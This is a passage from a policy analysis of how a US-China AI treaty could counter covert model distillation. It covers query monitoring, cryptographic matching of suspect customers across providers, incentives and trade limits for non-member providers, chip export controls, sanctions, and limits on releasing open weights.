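The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker between rival states. Banks that warn each other about malware usually face a common attacker, but in the dispute over Chinese distillation, the accused companies are also model providers. If Anthropic sent Alibaba a list of suspicious accounts and some of them belonged to Alibaba's own distillation team, Alibaba would learn which accounts Anthropic had found and could infer which ones it had missed. Alibaba switched quickly to a second group of accounts after a ban, and advance notice would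 have made that easier.

A rival could also misuse the channel by withholding reports about distillers that its government favours, or by reporting a competitor's honest customers in the hope that others would ban them. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai would gain little from receiving warnings, because their strongest models have open weights.

Governments with bad relations have promised each other limited cooperation before. In 2015 the United States and China agreed to answer each other's requests about malicious cyber activity. American officials later accused China of breaking its promise in that agreement not to steal trade secrets by hacking, so the precedent is mixed. The two sides would be most likely to help each other against a criminal group or a third state that both feared.

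For anything more, providers would probably have to report to a treaty body instead of to one another. The body could give every provider a general description of a new method while keeping account lists away from companies that might be involved. It would have to work quickly to stop campaigns as well as document them. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so a warning that took two weeks to pass through diplomatic channels might describe accounts the distiller had already abandoned.

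## Matching suspicious customers across borders without revealing them

To work out which reports from rival providers concern the same distiller, a treaty body has to compare customer details that no provider wants to hand over. Even where privacy and competition law would allow sharing, customer lists are commercial secrets, and a distiller who saw a list of suspects would learn which of its accounts were not yet under suspicion.

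Matching customers is worthwhile because distillers spread their accounts widely. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the US agencies said that Chinese companies sent requests through developers' own APIs, clouds, aggregators and grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". Executive Gov reports that the agencies want model providers, clouds and aggregators to correlate what they see. Payment details could connect the accounts, since Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. Matching cannot help against offline distillation because there are no customers to compare.

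### How a few known accounts expose the rest

Khilar designed a query monitor using a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, then ran it once on 17 later weeks of data not used in the design. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts, none busier than a typical user's.

The monitor raised false alarms 1.8% to 1.9% of the time, about twice its target of 1%. It caught undisguised campaigns, which took their questions from a published set of maths problems, in 86% to 100% of weeks, depending on the version of the monitor. But the campaign's accounts made up at least 14% of each sample. At a provider with 100,000 accounts, a campaign using 50 accounts would make up 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low.

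Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) report better figures in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. Their detector had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. It flagged 59% of traffic samples when attackers sent 5% of the queries, and 94% when they sent 10%. When Khilar tried the same method on whole weeks of real chats, it raised false alarms 11.6% of the time. Much of the difference is probably because Liu and colleagues took their ordinary traffic and calibration data from the same collections, whereas real users' topics change from week to week.

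Finding a campaign's accounts is far easier when some are known in advance. Khilar gave the program 15 of a campaign's 50 accounts (30%) and had it add the 50 accounts whose topics moved most closely with theirs. The program recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where the campaign made up 0.5% to 2% of the accounts.

A real provider would get worse results, because Khilar set the thresholds using the test data and gave the program the size of the campaign. The populations also combined accounts from different weeks, which probably made ordinary users look less coordinated than they are. If the 50 added accounts did not include the 15 known ones, at least 15 of the 50 belonged to ordinary users.

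The experiment used one service's records, so it does not show that accounts at one provider can be used to find accounts at another. Providers would have to make that link by matching customers. If the payment cards of Anthropic's suspects were also on file for 15 Google accounts, Google could use those 15 to look for the rest. Merging the providers' traffic would probably help less, because 50 campaign accounts among 10,000 at each of three providers are still only 0.5% of the total.

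### Shared lists and central bodies

Providers could send each other lists of indicators, report to a central body, or use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest.

| | Shared list | Central body | Private set intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees entries that match nothing | Every recipient | The body | Nobody |
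| Who can investigate a near match | Every recipient | The body | Usually nobody |
| Damage if one participant leaks | Everything it received | Little, unless the body itself leaks | The matches it received |
| Main requirement | Participants trust each other | Everyone trusts the body | Participants enter honest lists |

The largest public example of list sharing is Lantern, a child-safety programme in which companies share web addresses, account details and hashes of abusive images. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 31 enrolled companies, three of them financial institutions, and 983,602 shared entries. Companies used these entries to act against about 31,500 accounts that year. In one case, information from Twitch led Meta to a suspect in Britain, whom police later arrested.

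Only 6,941 of the entries, or 0.7%, were account information, the part most like a list of suspected distillers. The Tech Coalition reports that companies shared less of it than the year before. They also acted against fewer accounts than the 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, although reporting is voluntary and changes from year to year. None of Lantern's members is likely to be running the abuse that the others report, which is another advantage that a treaty would lack.

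Sending the lists to a central body would limit who sees them. In Canada, 106 research and educational institutions send readable network logs to CANARIE, which runs their shared network. CANARIE flags any outside address that contacts more than a certain number of institutions within a set time. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) cites research in which this rule caught 95% of attacks on several institutions, but argues that CANARIE receives far more personal data than it needs.

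The same rule would not work if AI companies compared their full customer lists, because many honest businesses pay several AI companies with the same card. At least one list in each comparison therefore has to be a list of suspects. The other can be a provider's full customer list, so a provider that has noticed nothing can still learn that it is hosting part of a campaign.

A treaty body could investigate the reports it received, compare accounts that match only roughly, and withhold the results from a provider it suspected. But the United States and China would each have to trust it with information about their companies' customers, and it would be an obvious target for spies.

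### Why hashing the identifiers is not enough

Hashing the lists before sharing them doesn't fully hide the customers on them. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but a recipient can hash every possible identifier and check which results appear in the list.

The older and still common internet address format allows about 4.3 billion addresses. One graphics card can compute about 10 billion hashes a second with a common function, so it could test them all in under half a second. A typical payment card number has 16 digits, but the last is a check digit calculated from the others, which leaves 10^15 possibilities. Testing them all would take about 28 hours, or a tenth of a second if the recipient knew the bank and therefore the first six digits.

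Adding a secret word to each identifier before hashing keeps outsiders from doing this, but not the other participants, who need the same secret word to compare their own customers. Long, random account numbers would be safe to hash, but different providers would have different numbers for the same customer.

### Private set intersection with two providers

Suppose provider A wants to know whether any of its customers are on provider B's list of suspected distillers. A has three customers, who pay with cards 1041, 2263 and 3307. B suspects the holders of cards 2263, 5518 and 7790. All the arithmetic below keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 4^5 = 1,024 becomes 12.

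1. Both providers use the same public hash function to turn each card number into a starting number.
2. A raises each of its starting numbers to a different random power, which it keeps secret, and sends the results to B.
3. B raises each of these to its own secret power, 3, and sends them back.
4. A undoes its random powers. What remains is each starting number raised to B's power.
5. B raises its suspects' starting numbers to the same power and sends the results in shuffled order.
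6. A looks for numbers that appear in both sets.

| A's card | Starting number | A's random power | A sends | B returns | After A undoes its power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| 2263 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| 3307 | 13 | 4 | 18 | 13 | 12 |

B's suspects have the starting numbers 4, 6 and 8, which become 18, 9 and 6. The only number in both sets is 18, so A learns that card 2263 is on B's list.

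A raised B's reply to the power of 9 to undo the power of 5. This works because powers repeat every 11 steps here, and 5 × 9 = 45 is one more than a multiple of 11.

B learns how many cards A checked but not which ones, because any card could have produced the number 12 with a suitable random power. A learns the length of B's list but cannot identify the holders of the other two cards by guessing, because it would need B's help to test each guess. B can limit how many guesses it processes. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method, so that A cannot work out B's secret power. Arpaci and colleagues use the exchange in steps 2 to 4 as part of a method for larger groups.

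### Matching among many providers

With dozens of providers, a treaty's members might want to reveal only the customers whom several providers suspect. In Arpaci and colleagues' method, each participant turns each entry into one point on a secret curve determined by that entry. A central computer, the aggregator, collects the points. If the threshold is two providers, the curve is a straight line through zero.

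For example, card 2263 might correspond to a line through zero with a slope of 5. Provider 1 sends 5 × 1 = 5, and provider 3 sends 5 × 3 = 15. The aggregator finds that the line through these two points passes through zero, so both providers must hold the same card. If provider 3 had sent 12 for a different card, the line would have missed zero. The aggregator never sees the card number, and it can recognise a match only when it has enough points. For a threshold of three, the providers would use a curve that takes three points to identify.

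The method is fast enough to use. With 33 institutions and up to 144,045 addresses at each, it took 170 seconds on real Canadian network logs. The best earlier method would have taken several days.

In the simpler version, the participants share a secret key that the aggregator must not learn. If any participant gave the aggregator this key, it could test guesses as easily as with ordinary hashes. Another version splits the secret among several key holders. It needs more communication but stays secure as long as at least one key holder does not collude with the aggregator. Under a treaty, the United States and China could each run a key holder.

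### What tax investigators already use

Financial investigators have long had the same problem as AI providers. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) explains that evidence of complex financial crime is often spread across several organisations, and privacy rules keep them from linking it. Dutch and British investigators started FCInet, a network for tax and financial-crime investigators that grew out of a 2015 meeting in Amsterdam. *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) describes how it works.

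An agency makes a list of suspects and chooses which foreign agencies to share it with in encoded form. Software converts each name and birth date on the list into several numbers and marks all of these numbers in a single pattern, called a filter. The agency sends only the filter. The recipient computes numbers for its own suspects in the same way, and a suspect whose numbers are all marked counts as a match. The sender does not learn of the match. To learn more, the recipient must formally request legal assistance.

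The EU's financial intelligence units use the same technique in a system called FIU.net. O’Donoghue (2025) reports in *FIU.net goes live, sharing fincrime info among EU states* that an upgraded version went into service in February 2025 and also connects Europol.

These systems show that agencies in different countries can routinely match suspects without a central database. They are weaker evidence that rival states could do the same, because Geelhoed and Hoving's FCInet-funded research covered only European countries and close partners such as Canada and Australia. A filter also gives its sender less control than private set intersection does, because the mathematics doesn't stop a recipient from testing people it has no file on.

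### Dishonest participants

| Problem | What cryptography can do | What needs an audit or investigation |
|---|---|---|
| False entries | Require several reports, and record who made them | Whether there is evidence behind an entry |
| Withheld entries | Nothing | Whether a provider reports what it finds |
| Testing what a rival has detected | Limit the number of entries and who gets the results | Why each entry is on the list |
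| Different identifiers for one customer | Tolerate small differences | Which records belong together |
| Honest customers on the list | Require several reports | Whether the customer was distilling |

Private set intersection hides what is on a list, which also makes false entries hard to detect. Arpaci and colleagues assume that participants follow the procedure, and acknowledge that even stronger protocols cannot stop someone from entering made-up data. A provider could list a competitor's best customers as suspects, although with a threshold of three, two other providers would also have to list them. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) adds a record of who contributed each matching entry, so that participants can be held responsible for their lists. Its intended uses include finding bank accounts that launder money for others.

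Inspectors could also ask for the evidence behind a random sample of entries. If 5% of a list is false, checking 60 entries has a 95% chance of finding at least one false one (1 − 0.95^60). But if a provider adds only ten false entries to a list of 10,000, the chance falls to about 6%. Random checks would catch careless lists but usually miss a few deliberately false entries, so somebody also has to check every match before acting on it.

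Withholding may be the more common problem. Only 15 of Lantern's 31 companies shared any entries in 2025, up from eight the year before, even though all had joined to fight the same crime. No protocol can show whether a provider that submits an empty list has found no suspicious customers or is withholding them. A treaty body could test for withholding by running imitation campaigns, as it might with outside providers, but it would also need the right to inspect monitoring logs.

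The hardest participant to deal with is a provider that also distils. It could enter the payment cards behind its own fraudulent accounts and learn from the matches which ones its rivals had found. Private set intersection would hide only the rivals' other entries, which matter less to the distiller. FCInet has a similar weakness, since a recipient that knows how the sender chose its suspects can also tell from a match why the sender listed that person.

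One remedy is to change who hears about a match. In the design by Arpaci and colleagues, the aggregator sees which participants hold a matching entry and notifies them. A treaty body running the aggregator could delay that notice, ask one trusted provider for the card number, and investigate before telling the others. This would be slower, and the body would have to decide whom to trust.

### One customer with several identifiers

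A distiller may pay one provider with an American card and another through a Chinese payment app. No cryptographic method can match those payments, because the two providers' records have no identifier in common. Even payments from the same card may not match, because many companies store only a substitute for the card number, which their payment processor issues and which differs between merchants. A treaty would therefore have to involve payment companies or require providers to collect another common identifier, such as a company registration number.

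Names are easier to compare but less precise. FCInet's software puts names and dates into one format, removes special characters, and can treat "Jon" and "John" as the same name. It still misses a suspect who uses an alias, and the more variation it accepts, the more unrelated people it matches. Researchers are actively studying fuzzy private set intersection, which finds entries that are close but not identical. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) is a recent example. Fuzzy matching would not help with card numbers, since two similar numbers usually belong to unrelated people.

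Prompts may suit approximate matching better. *BinaryShield* (2025) turns a suspicious prompt into a string of ones and zeros, with similar prompts producing similar strings. It then flips some of the digits at random before sharing the string. Each digit stays unchanged with probability e^α/(e^α + 1), where a lower α gives more privacy. At α = 2, about 88% of the digits stay unchanged, while strings for unrelated prompts would agree on roughly half. This could match reworded prompts, which ordinary hashes cannot do. However, *BinaryShield* is meant for prompts that try to hijack a model, and distillers' questions often look like ordinary users' questions.

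### Customers flagged by mistake

FCInet produces some false matches on purpose, because a recipient that cannot be sure of a match learns less about the people on the list. The sender sets the rate of false matches, and Geelhoed and Hoving give one in 1,000 and one in seven as examples. If a provider checked 100,000 customers at the lower rate and ten of them were real suspects, it would get about 110 matches, about 100 of them false. At the higher rate, it would get more than 14,000 matches.

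Private set intersection on exact identifiers produces almost no random matches of this kind, but it can't correct errors in the providers' lists. In Khilar's tests, honest teams evaluating the model with a standard set of maths questions triggered the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as distillers did. Such a team would probably test several companies' models with the same questions and pay with the same card. Several providers might then report it independently, and under a threshold of three, their mistaken reports would appear to confirm each other.

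Other online safety systems rely on human review to catch errors, though practice varies. *Beyond Accuracy*, a thesis on shared databases of illegal content, found that some accept an entry after one person checks it, while others require three. Entries in Lantern never trigger automatic action. A company that receives one must find a violation of its own rules before closing an account, and companies can withdraw entries they shared. A treaty body could adopt both of Lantern's rules and add a right of appeal, which would require telling customers that another provider's report had contributed to the decision.

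Such reviews take time and distillers move quickly, so a provider could ask the customer for proof of identity or limit the number of queries while the review is under way. An honest evaluation team could put up with either measure for a few days, but a distiller using a false identity would have trouble providing the proof.

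## Ways to bring outside providers in or limit what they offer

Monitoring and customer matching work only at providers that take part, so a treaty also needs ways to deal with the rest. Its members can reward states for joining, penalise them for staying outside, or restrict the publication of strong models. A provider that sees no reason to monitor may respond to a reward, and one that profits from customers driven away by monitoring elsewhere may respond to losing a market, but a government that wants to help another state distil models may respond to neither.

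### Rewards for joining

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. Their draft would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Chips are the obvious reward because the two countries control most of them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%. A state that cannot buy enough chips could receive some for a declared facility if the providers within its borders started monitoring queries.

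Offering chips to states that join would probably work best with indifferent providers. The members would give up scarce chips and have more data centres to inspect. The offer fails if a state takes the chips and then leaves. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But chips become outdated quickly, so a supplier can punish a state that leaves by withholding the next generation.

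Members could also offer access to strong closed models. This is cheaper than giving away chips, but any new customer might distil the models, so providers would need good monitoring. States might also doubt that the access would last. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. A government that had given up its own AI project in return for access would want a guarantee against such an order, perhaps a copy of the model in a secured data centre in its own territory.

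### Adherence without membership

Some governments cannot join a treaty, or cannot be seen to join one. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a treaty party. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for AI similar to Taiwan's under the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it has repeatedly said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

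A provider in a non-party state could join query monitoring even if its government stayed outside the treaty. It would sign a contract with the treaty body, install a monitor and admit auditors. This would cover companies that are willing to be monitored but whose governments won't join, and it would cost little more than the monitoring itself. The treaty body should count such a provider as monitored only if auditors can test it, because a promise alone would be easy to break.

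Taiwan had strong reasons to cooperate because it depended on the United States for nuclear fuel and military protection. American pressure ended its secret weapons research in 1988. A provider with no such dependence could cancel its contract whenever monitoring became expensive. Its government could also order it to exempt a favoured customer, and the contract would not override that order. Easy terms for non-members also give hesitant states less reason to join.

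### How two earlier treaties used trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, both restricted trade with states that had not joined.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1989 |
| Trade banned with non-parties | The most dangerous chemicals from the start, and a second group from 2000 | Imports of the main ozone-damaging chemicals from 1990, exports from 1993 |
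| Exception | A third group, with many civilian uses, if the buyer's government certifies the use | Non-parties that show they meet the protocol's limits |
| Other reasons to join | Help with protection against chemical attack | A fund for developing countries' costs, and ten extra years to comply |
| States still outside | Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan | None since 2009 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules gave companies a reason to lobby for membership. The American chemical industry's trade association estimated that its members could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. But trade rules have done little to persuade governments with military reasons for staying out. Syria joined in 2013 only under the threat of American air strikes.

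The Montreal Protocol combined pressure with money. China and India at first declined to join because they did not want to pay for expensive substitutes, but they joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties agreed to create a fund to help cover the cost. The protocol's exception for compliant non-parties is also a useful model for AI, because it distinguishes governments that only refuse to sign from those that refuse to comply.

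Trade limits hurt outside providers more as membership grows, but the reward for being the last provider that does not monitor also grows. Suppose ten states have one provider each, and each provider earns $10 million a year from customers in each of the other nine states. Suppose also that members ban purchases from outside providers. Customers who want to avoid monitoring spend a further $70 million, through resellers if necessary, and the outside providers share it equally.

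| Members | An outsider's lost sales | Its income from customers avoiding monitoring | Net cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 7 | $70 million | $23 million | $47 million |
| 9 | $90 million | $70 million | $20 million |

In this invented case, the pressure to join is greatest when most states have joined, then falls for the last one. A negotiator should therefore keep something valuable to offer that last state.

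### Why software is harder to block than chemicals

A factory that uses a banned chemical has to keep buying it, and customs officers can stop each shipment. But a distiller needs only one copy of an open-weight model, which it can download for free and keep. A later trade ban would not affect that copy, and because the download was free, the developer would not lose a sale to the distiller.

Products made using a banned good are another problem. The Montreal Protocol's members banned imports of some products, such as refrigerators, that contained ozone-damaging chemicals. They also considered banning products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A student model is like those electronics because a customs officer cannot tell which teacher model was used to train it.

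Paid access to a closed model is closer to ordinary trade. The provider needs servers, contracts and a way to receive payment, and treaty members can interfere with all three. They could forbid their cloud companies to resell an unmonitored provider's models, and their businesses to buy from it. These bans would target providers that profit from customers leaving monitored competitors, but would fail against a provider that earns most of its income at home or whose government covers its losses.

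The ban would also hurt users in the member states. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that many American companies already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to trace. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product, and replacing it can take months. The committees compare this with Huawei's telecoms equipment, for which Congress had to set aside $5 billion in removal funding. The committees want to reduce American reliance on China, but the tracing problem they describe would also make a ban on such models hard to enforce.

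### Export controls on chips

The MIRI draft's strictest measures apply to non-parties. Members would block exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to them, and could add sanctions and visa bans. If a state still worked towards superintelligence, members could take unspecified further steps to disrupt that work, but few governments would threaten such steps over a provider's missing query logs.

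Chip controls can slow an outside provider's development of its next teacher model and limit how many customers it can serve. They do nothing about models that already exist, and they barely affect offline distillation, because sixteen chips can be enough for it.

Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. A new rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which took effect on 19 November, aims to stop companies from avoiding existing limits in this way (BIS, 2026). Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

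People who spoke to Reuters for the article in The Business Times said Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, could be delayed until 2027. But on 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, better design can make up for part of the missing computing.

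The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster says the stated reason was the risk of diversion to China. A treaty's supporters would want these countries to join, but the countries may resent controls aimed at China. Offering to lift the licence requirement for states that join would give them an incentive to do so.

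Enforcement can take years. On 24 November the Commerce Department blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm, on suspicion of diverting chips to China. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the investigation began in 2024. Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted restricted chips and will contest the listing (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

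Chip shortages may also make the distillation problem worse. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese start-ups struggle to both serve users and train their next models on the chips they have. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the users. A chip embargo could therefore push a provider to switch from a paid service to open weights, which would remove any chance of monitoring how its models are used.

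### Sanctions on laboratories

Just Security's article proposes three steps against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The first is to add them to the Entity List, an American list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence.

| Step | What the United States would do | A likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the laboratories on the Entity List and normally refuse licences | New subsidiaries, or chips rented abroad |
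| 2 | Stop American cloud companies from supplying them with training computing, and sanction individuals and account resellers | Foreign cloud companies |
| 3 | Freeze the laboratories' assets and threaten foreign cloud companies that help them | Chinese chips and cloud companies with no American business |

The article recommends moving gradually and publishing the conditions for lifting each measure, because the aim is to change the laboratories' behaviour. It warns that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States has little capacity to process. It also cites findings that listed Chinese companies set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

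Z.ai's record suggests that the Entity List alone would do little to limit what outside providers offer. The United States listed the company, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, but it still released GLM-5.3 in September 2026. According to the House committees, a US government institute identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Z.ai might have released something stronger without the listing, but the listing did not stop it from becoming an important teacher outside the treaty's coverage.

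These sanctions would punish laboratories for using false accounts to distil American models. A treaty would instead have to deal with companies in non-party states that do not monitor their own customers, which breaks no rule. Sanctions against such a company would punish its state for not signing, and members of the World Trade Organization would probably have to justify them on national security grounds. Collective decisions under the MIRI draft also require consensus between the two founders, the United States and China, so either could protect a friendly state by blocking sanctions.

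### The American debate after Kimi K3

Kimi K3's arrival in July forced Washington to take a position on both distillation and open weights. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the model's arrival squeezed a year of unsettled policy arguments into one news cycle.

The White House supports open-weight models but opposes covert distillation of American models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that White House science adviser Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but described large covert campaigns as theft. Treasury Secretary Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". When reporters asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy issue, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called it technical.

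The American position distinguishes cases by how a developer obtained the answers, so it is closer to a rule against fraud than to a limit on dangerous abilities.

The threats have led to little action over distillation so far. Even before Kimi K3, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). By mid-October, the administration had listed nobody for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The Alibaba subsidiary's listing in November concerned chips.

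The House committees' report, dated 20 November, calls for penalizing those who extract American models' abilities. Its other main recommendations are to build an American alternative to Chinese models, find out which models companies are running, share threat information and work with allies. The United States may not accept a general limit on open weights.

### Whether China is holding weights back

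Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models. Companies have had to register exports of these technologies since that day, under the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November.

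The numerical limits come from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) lists them as more than 10^26 FLOP of training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking in ability. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a ministry spokesperson explained to 谢 and 黄 (2026) how the controls would apply to restricted models.

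| Way of offering a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | Automatic licence |
| Answering queries through an API or an app | No export control |
| Installing the model on the company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Installing a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export control |
| Other local installation abroad | Covered |

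The proposal therefore leaves distillers' main routes open. They can still query a Chinese model through its API, and a developer can still publish weights almost as soon as it reports them. But according to the CCTV-linked account, companies could not export large models trained on what China classifies as "core data". The ministry also plans to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, partly because non-state groups might obtain it.

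DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration, according to the same account. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the rules appeared, although the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. The authorities show no sign yet of stopping major releases. But the registration system could give them notice before a release, and a treaty could add a safety test at that point.

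Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and goodwill abroad, and they undercut expensive American services. He doubts that fear of dissidents will end the releases, because the state already watches domestic internet use closely, and thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change officials' minds. If he is right, China might accept limits on models' hacking skills well before it accepts a general limit on open weights.

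### Four kinds of limit on open weights

| Rule | Gap it could close | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release above a set ability | New open-weight teachers from member states | Developers lose users and attention | A non-party publishes an equally good model |
| Testing before release | Releases with a dangerous skill | Secret tests and skilled testers | Somebody trains the skill into the model later |
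| Delayed release | The period before defenders are ready | Models are older when users get them | The delay ends, or the weights leak |
| Duties for companies that host the model | Customers without chips of their own | Identity checks and query logs | A state runs its own copy |

A release limit has to apply before publication because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A sensible limit would be just above the level of the best public model, since a lower one would burden developers without denying distillers anything. A developer that wanted to publish a stronger model might move to a non-party state, so members would have to control exports of unpublished weights too.

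Testing allows more releases than a fixed limit does. Testers should remove a model's refusals and train it further, as a hostile user would. That may still not be enough, because a state can spend far more on adding skills than a testing institute can.

The value of a delay depends on how much the best closed models improve in the meantime. If they gain 2 points a month, roughly their pace on Epoch AI's index in 2026, publishing a model six months late widens its gap with them by 12 points. If a treaty has stopped progress, the delay doesn't widen the gap, and the only benefit is time to prepare, which can still matter. The House committees say GLM-5.3's hacking ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A further six-month delay would have given defenders eleven months to fix flaws instead of five.

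Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Companies that host open-weight models may be one, because the largest models need more chips than most customers own. Monitoring by these hosts would catch a small group that rents access. But a state with sixteen chips could avoid the hosts by running a model itself, so duties for hosts cannot replace a limit on release.

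### The arguments for and against limits

The best argument for limiting what outside providers offer is that releasing one model's weights can permanently defeat monitoring up to that model's level of capability. If the treaty stops members from training stronger models, publishing the weights of the best existing model would leave query monitoring with nothing to protect, because every state, including non-signatories, could copy that model without being detected.

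Evidence of direct harm is also growing. The House committees cite public reports on break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. The attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These break-ins do not show that the attack would have failed without AI, or that the attacker could not have used another model.

Opponents reply that wide access also improves security. Defenders can study an open-weight model, use it to search their own code for flaws, and keep confidential data on their own machines. They also don't depend on a company or government that might cut them off, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency reviewed the subject and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The models have become much better at hacking since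 then, so that finding is now weak support for either side.

Poorer countries have a particular reason to object to a release limit, because it would leave them buying the strongest AI from a few companies, mostly American, under a treaty that the United States and China run. Open weights let local developers adapt a model to their own languages and needs. But the most capable open models can need hardware worth millions of dollars, as Webster notes, so many of these developers rely on smaller models, which a high limit would not affect. Treaty members could also offer poorer countries subsidised access to larger models in return for accepting the limit.

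American free speech law is a further obstacle. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but a year later another court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. No court has settled how this applies to model weights, which are numbers that a computer produced. A treaty would not remove the obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. A narrow limit on models that show dangerous skills in testing would have a better chance in court than a ban on publishing large models.

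The most serious practical objection is displacement, where distillers switch to models that a limit does not cover. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, lags the best closed model by almost twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Limiting only American developers would gain nothing, because distillers could still use Kimi. If the limit bound only Chinese developers, Ergo and its successors would, over time, be the best new releases left. Limiting developers in both countries would do much more, because Mistral Large 4 scores well below Kimi on general tests.

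On balance, a limit seems worthwhile if the United States and China both accept it and it applies only to models that pass tests for a few dangerous skills. Without China, it would mostly take customers away from American developers.

### An order of action

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States and China stopped without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That is some time for recruiting others, but open releases could use it up much sooner. A negotiator who cannot get every state could proceed in this order:

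1. **Start monitoring at the American companies with the strongest closed models, and at the clouds and aggregators that sell them.** American law can require this before any treaty exists.
2. **Agree with China on testing before release.** The agreement should begin with hacking skills, which China already wants to control, and build on its registration system. This comes early because a mistaken release is permanent.
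3. **Test the models that remain outside.** If an uncovered teacher already has a dangerous skill, put money into defending against that skill, since more monitoring will not contain it.
4. **Recruit the provider with the best unmonitored closed model.** Offer to pay for monitoring, and add chips or model access if necessary. If its government will not sign, accept a direct contract with audits.
5. **Announce trade limits that start a year or two later.** They should cover paid services from unmonitored providers above the capability line, and exempt any non-member that allows audits. The delay gives companies time to press their governments to join.
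6. **Use chip controls and sanctions against the few that still refuse and could soon build a better teacher.** Publish the conditions for lifting them, and watch for a provider that responds by releasing its weights.
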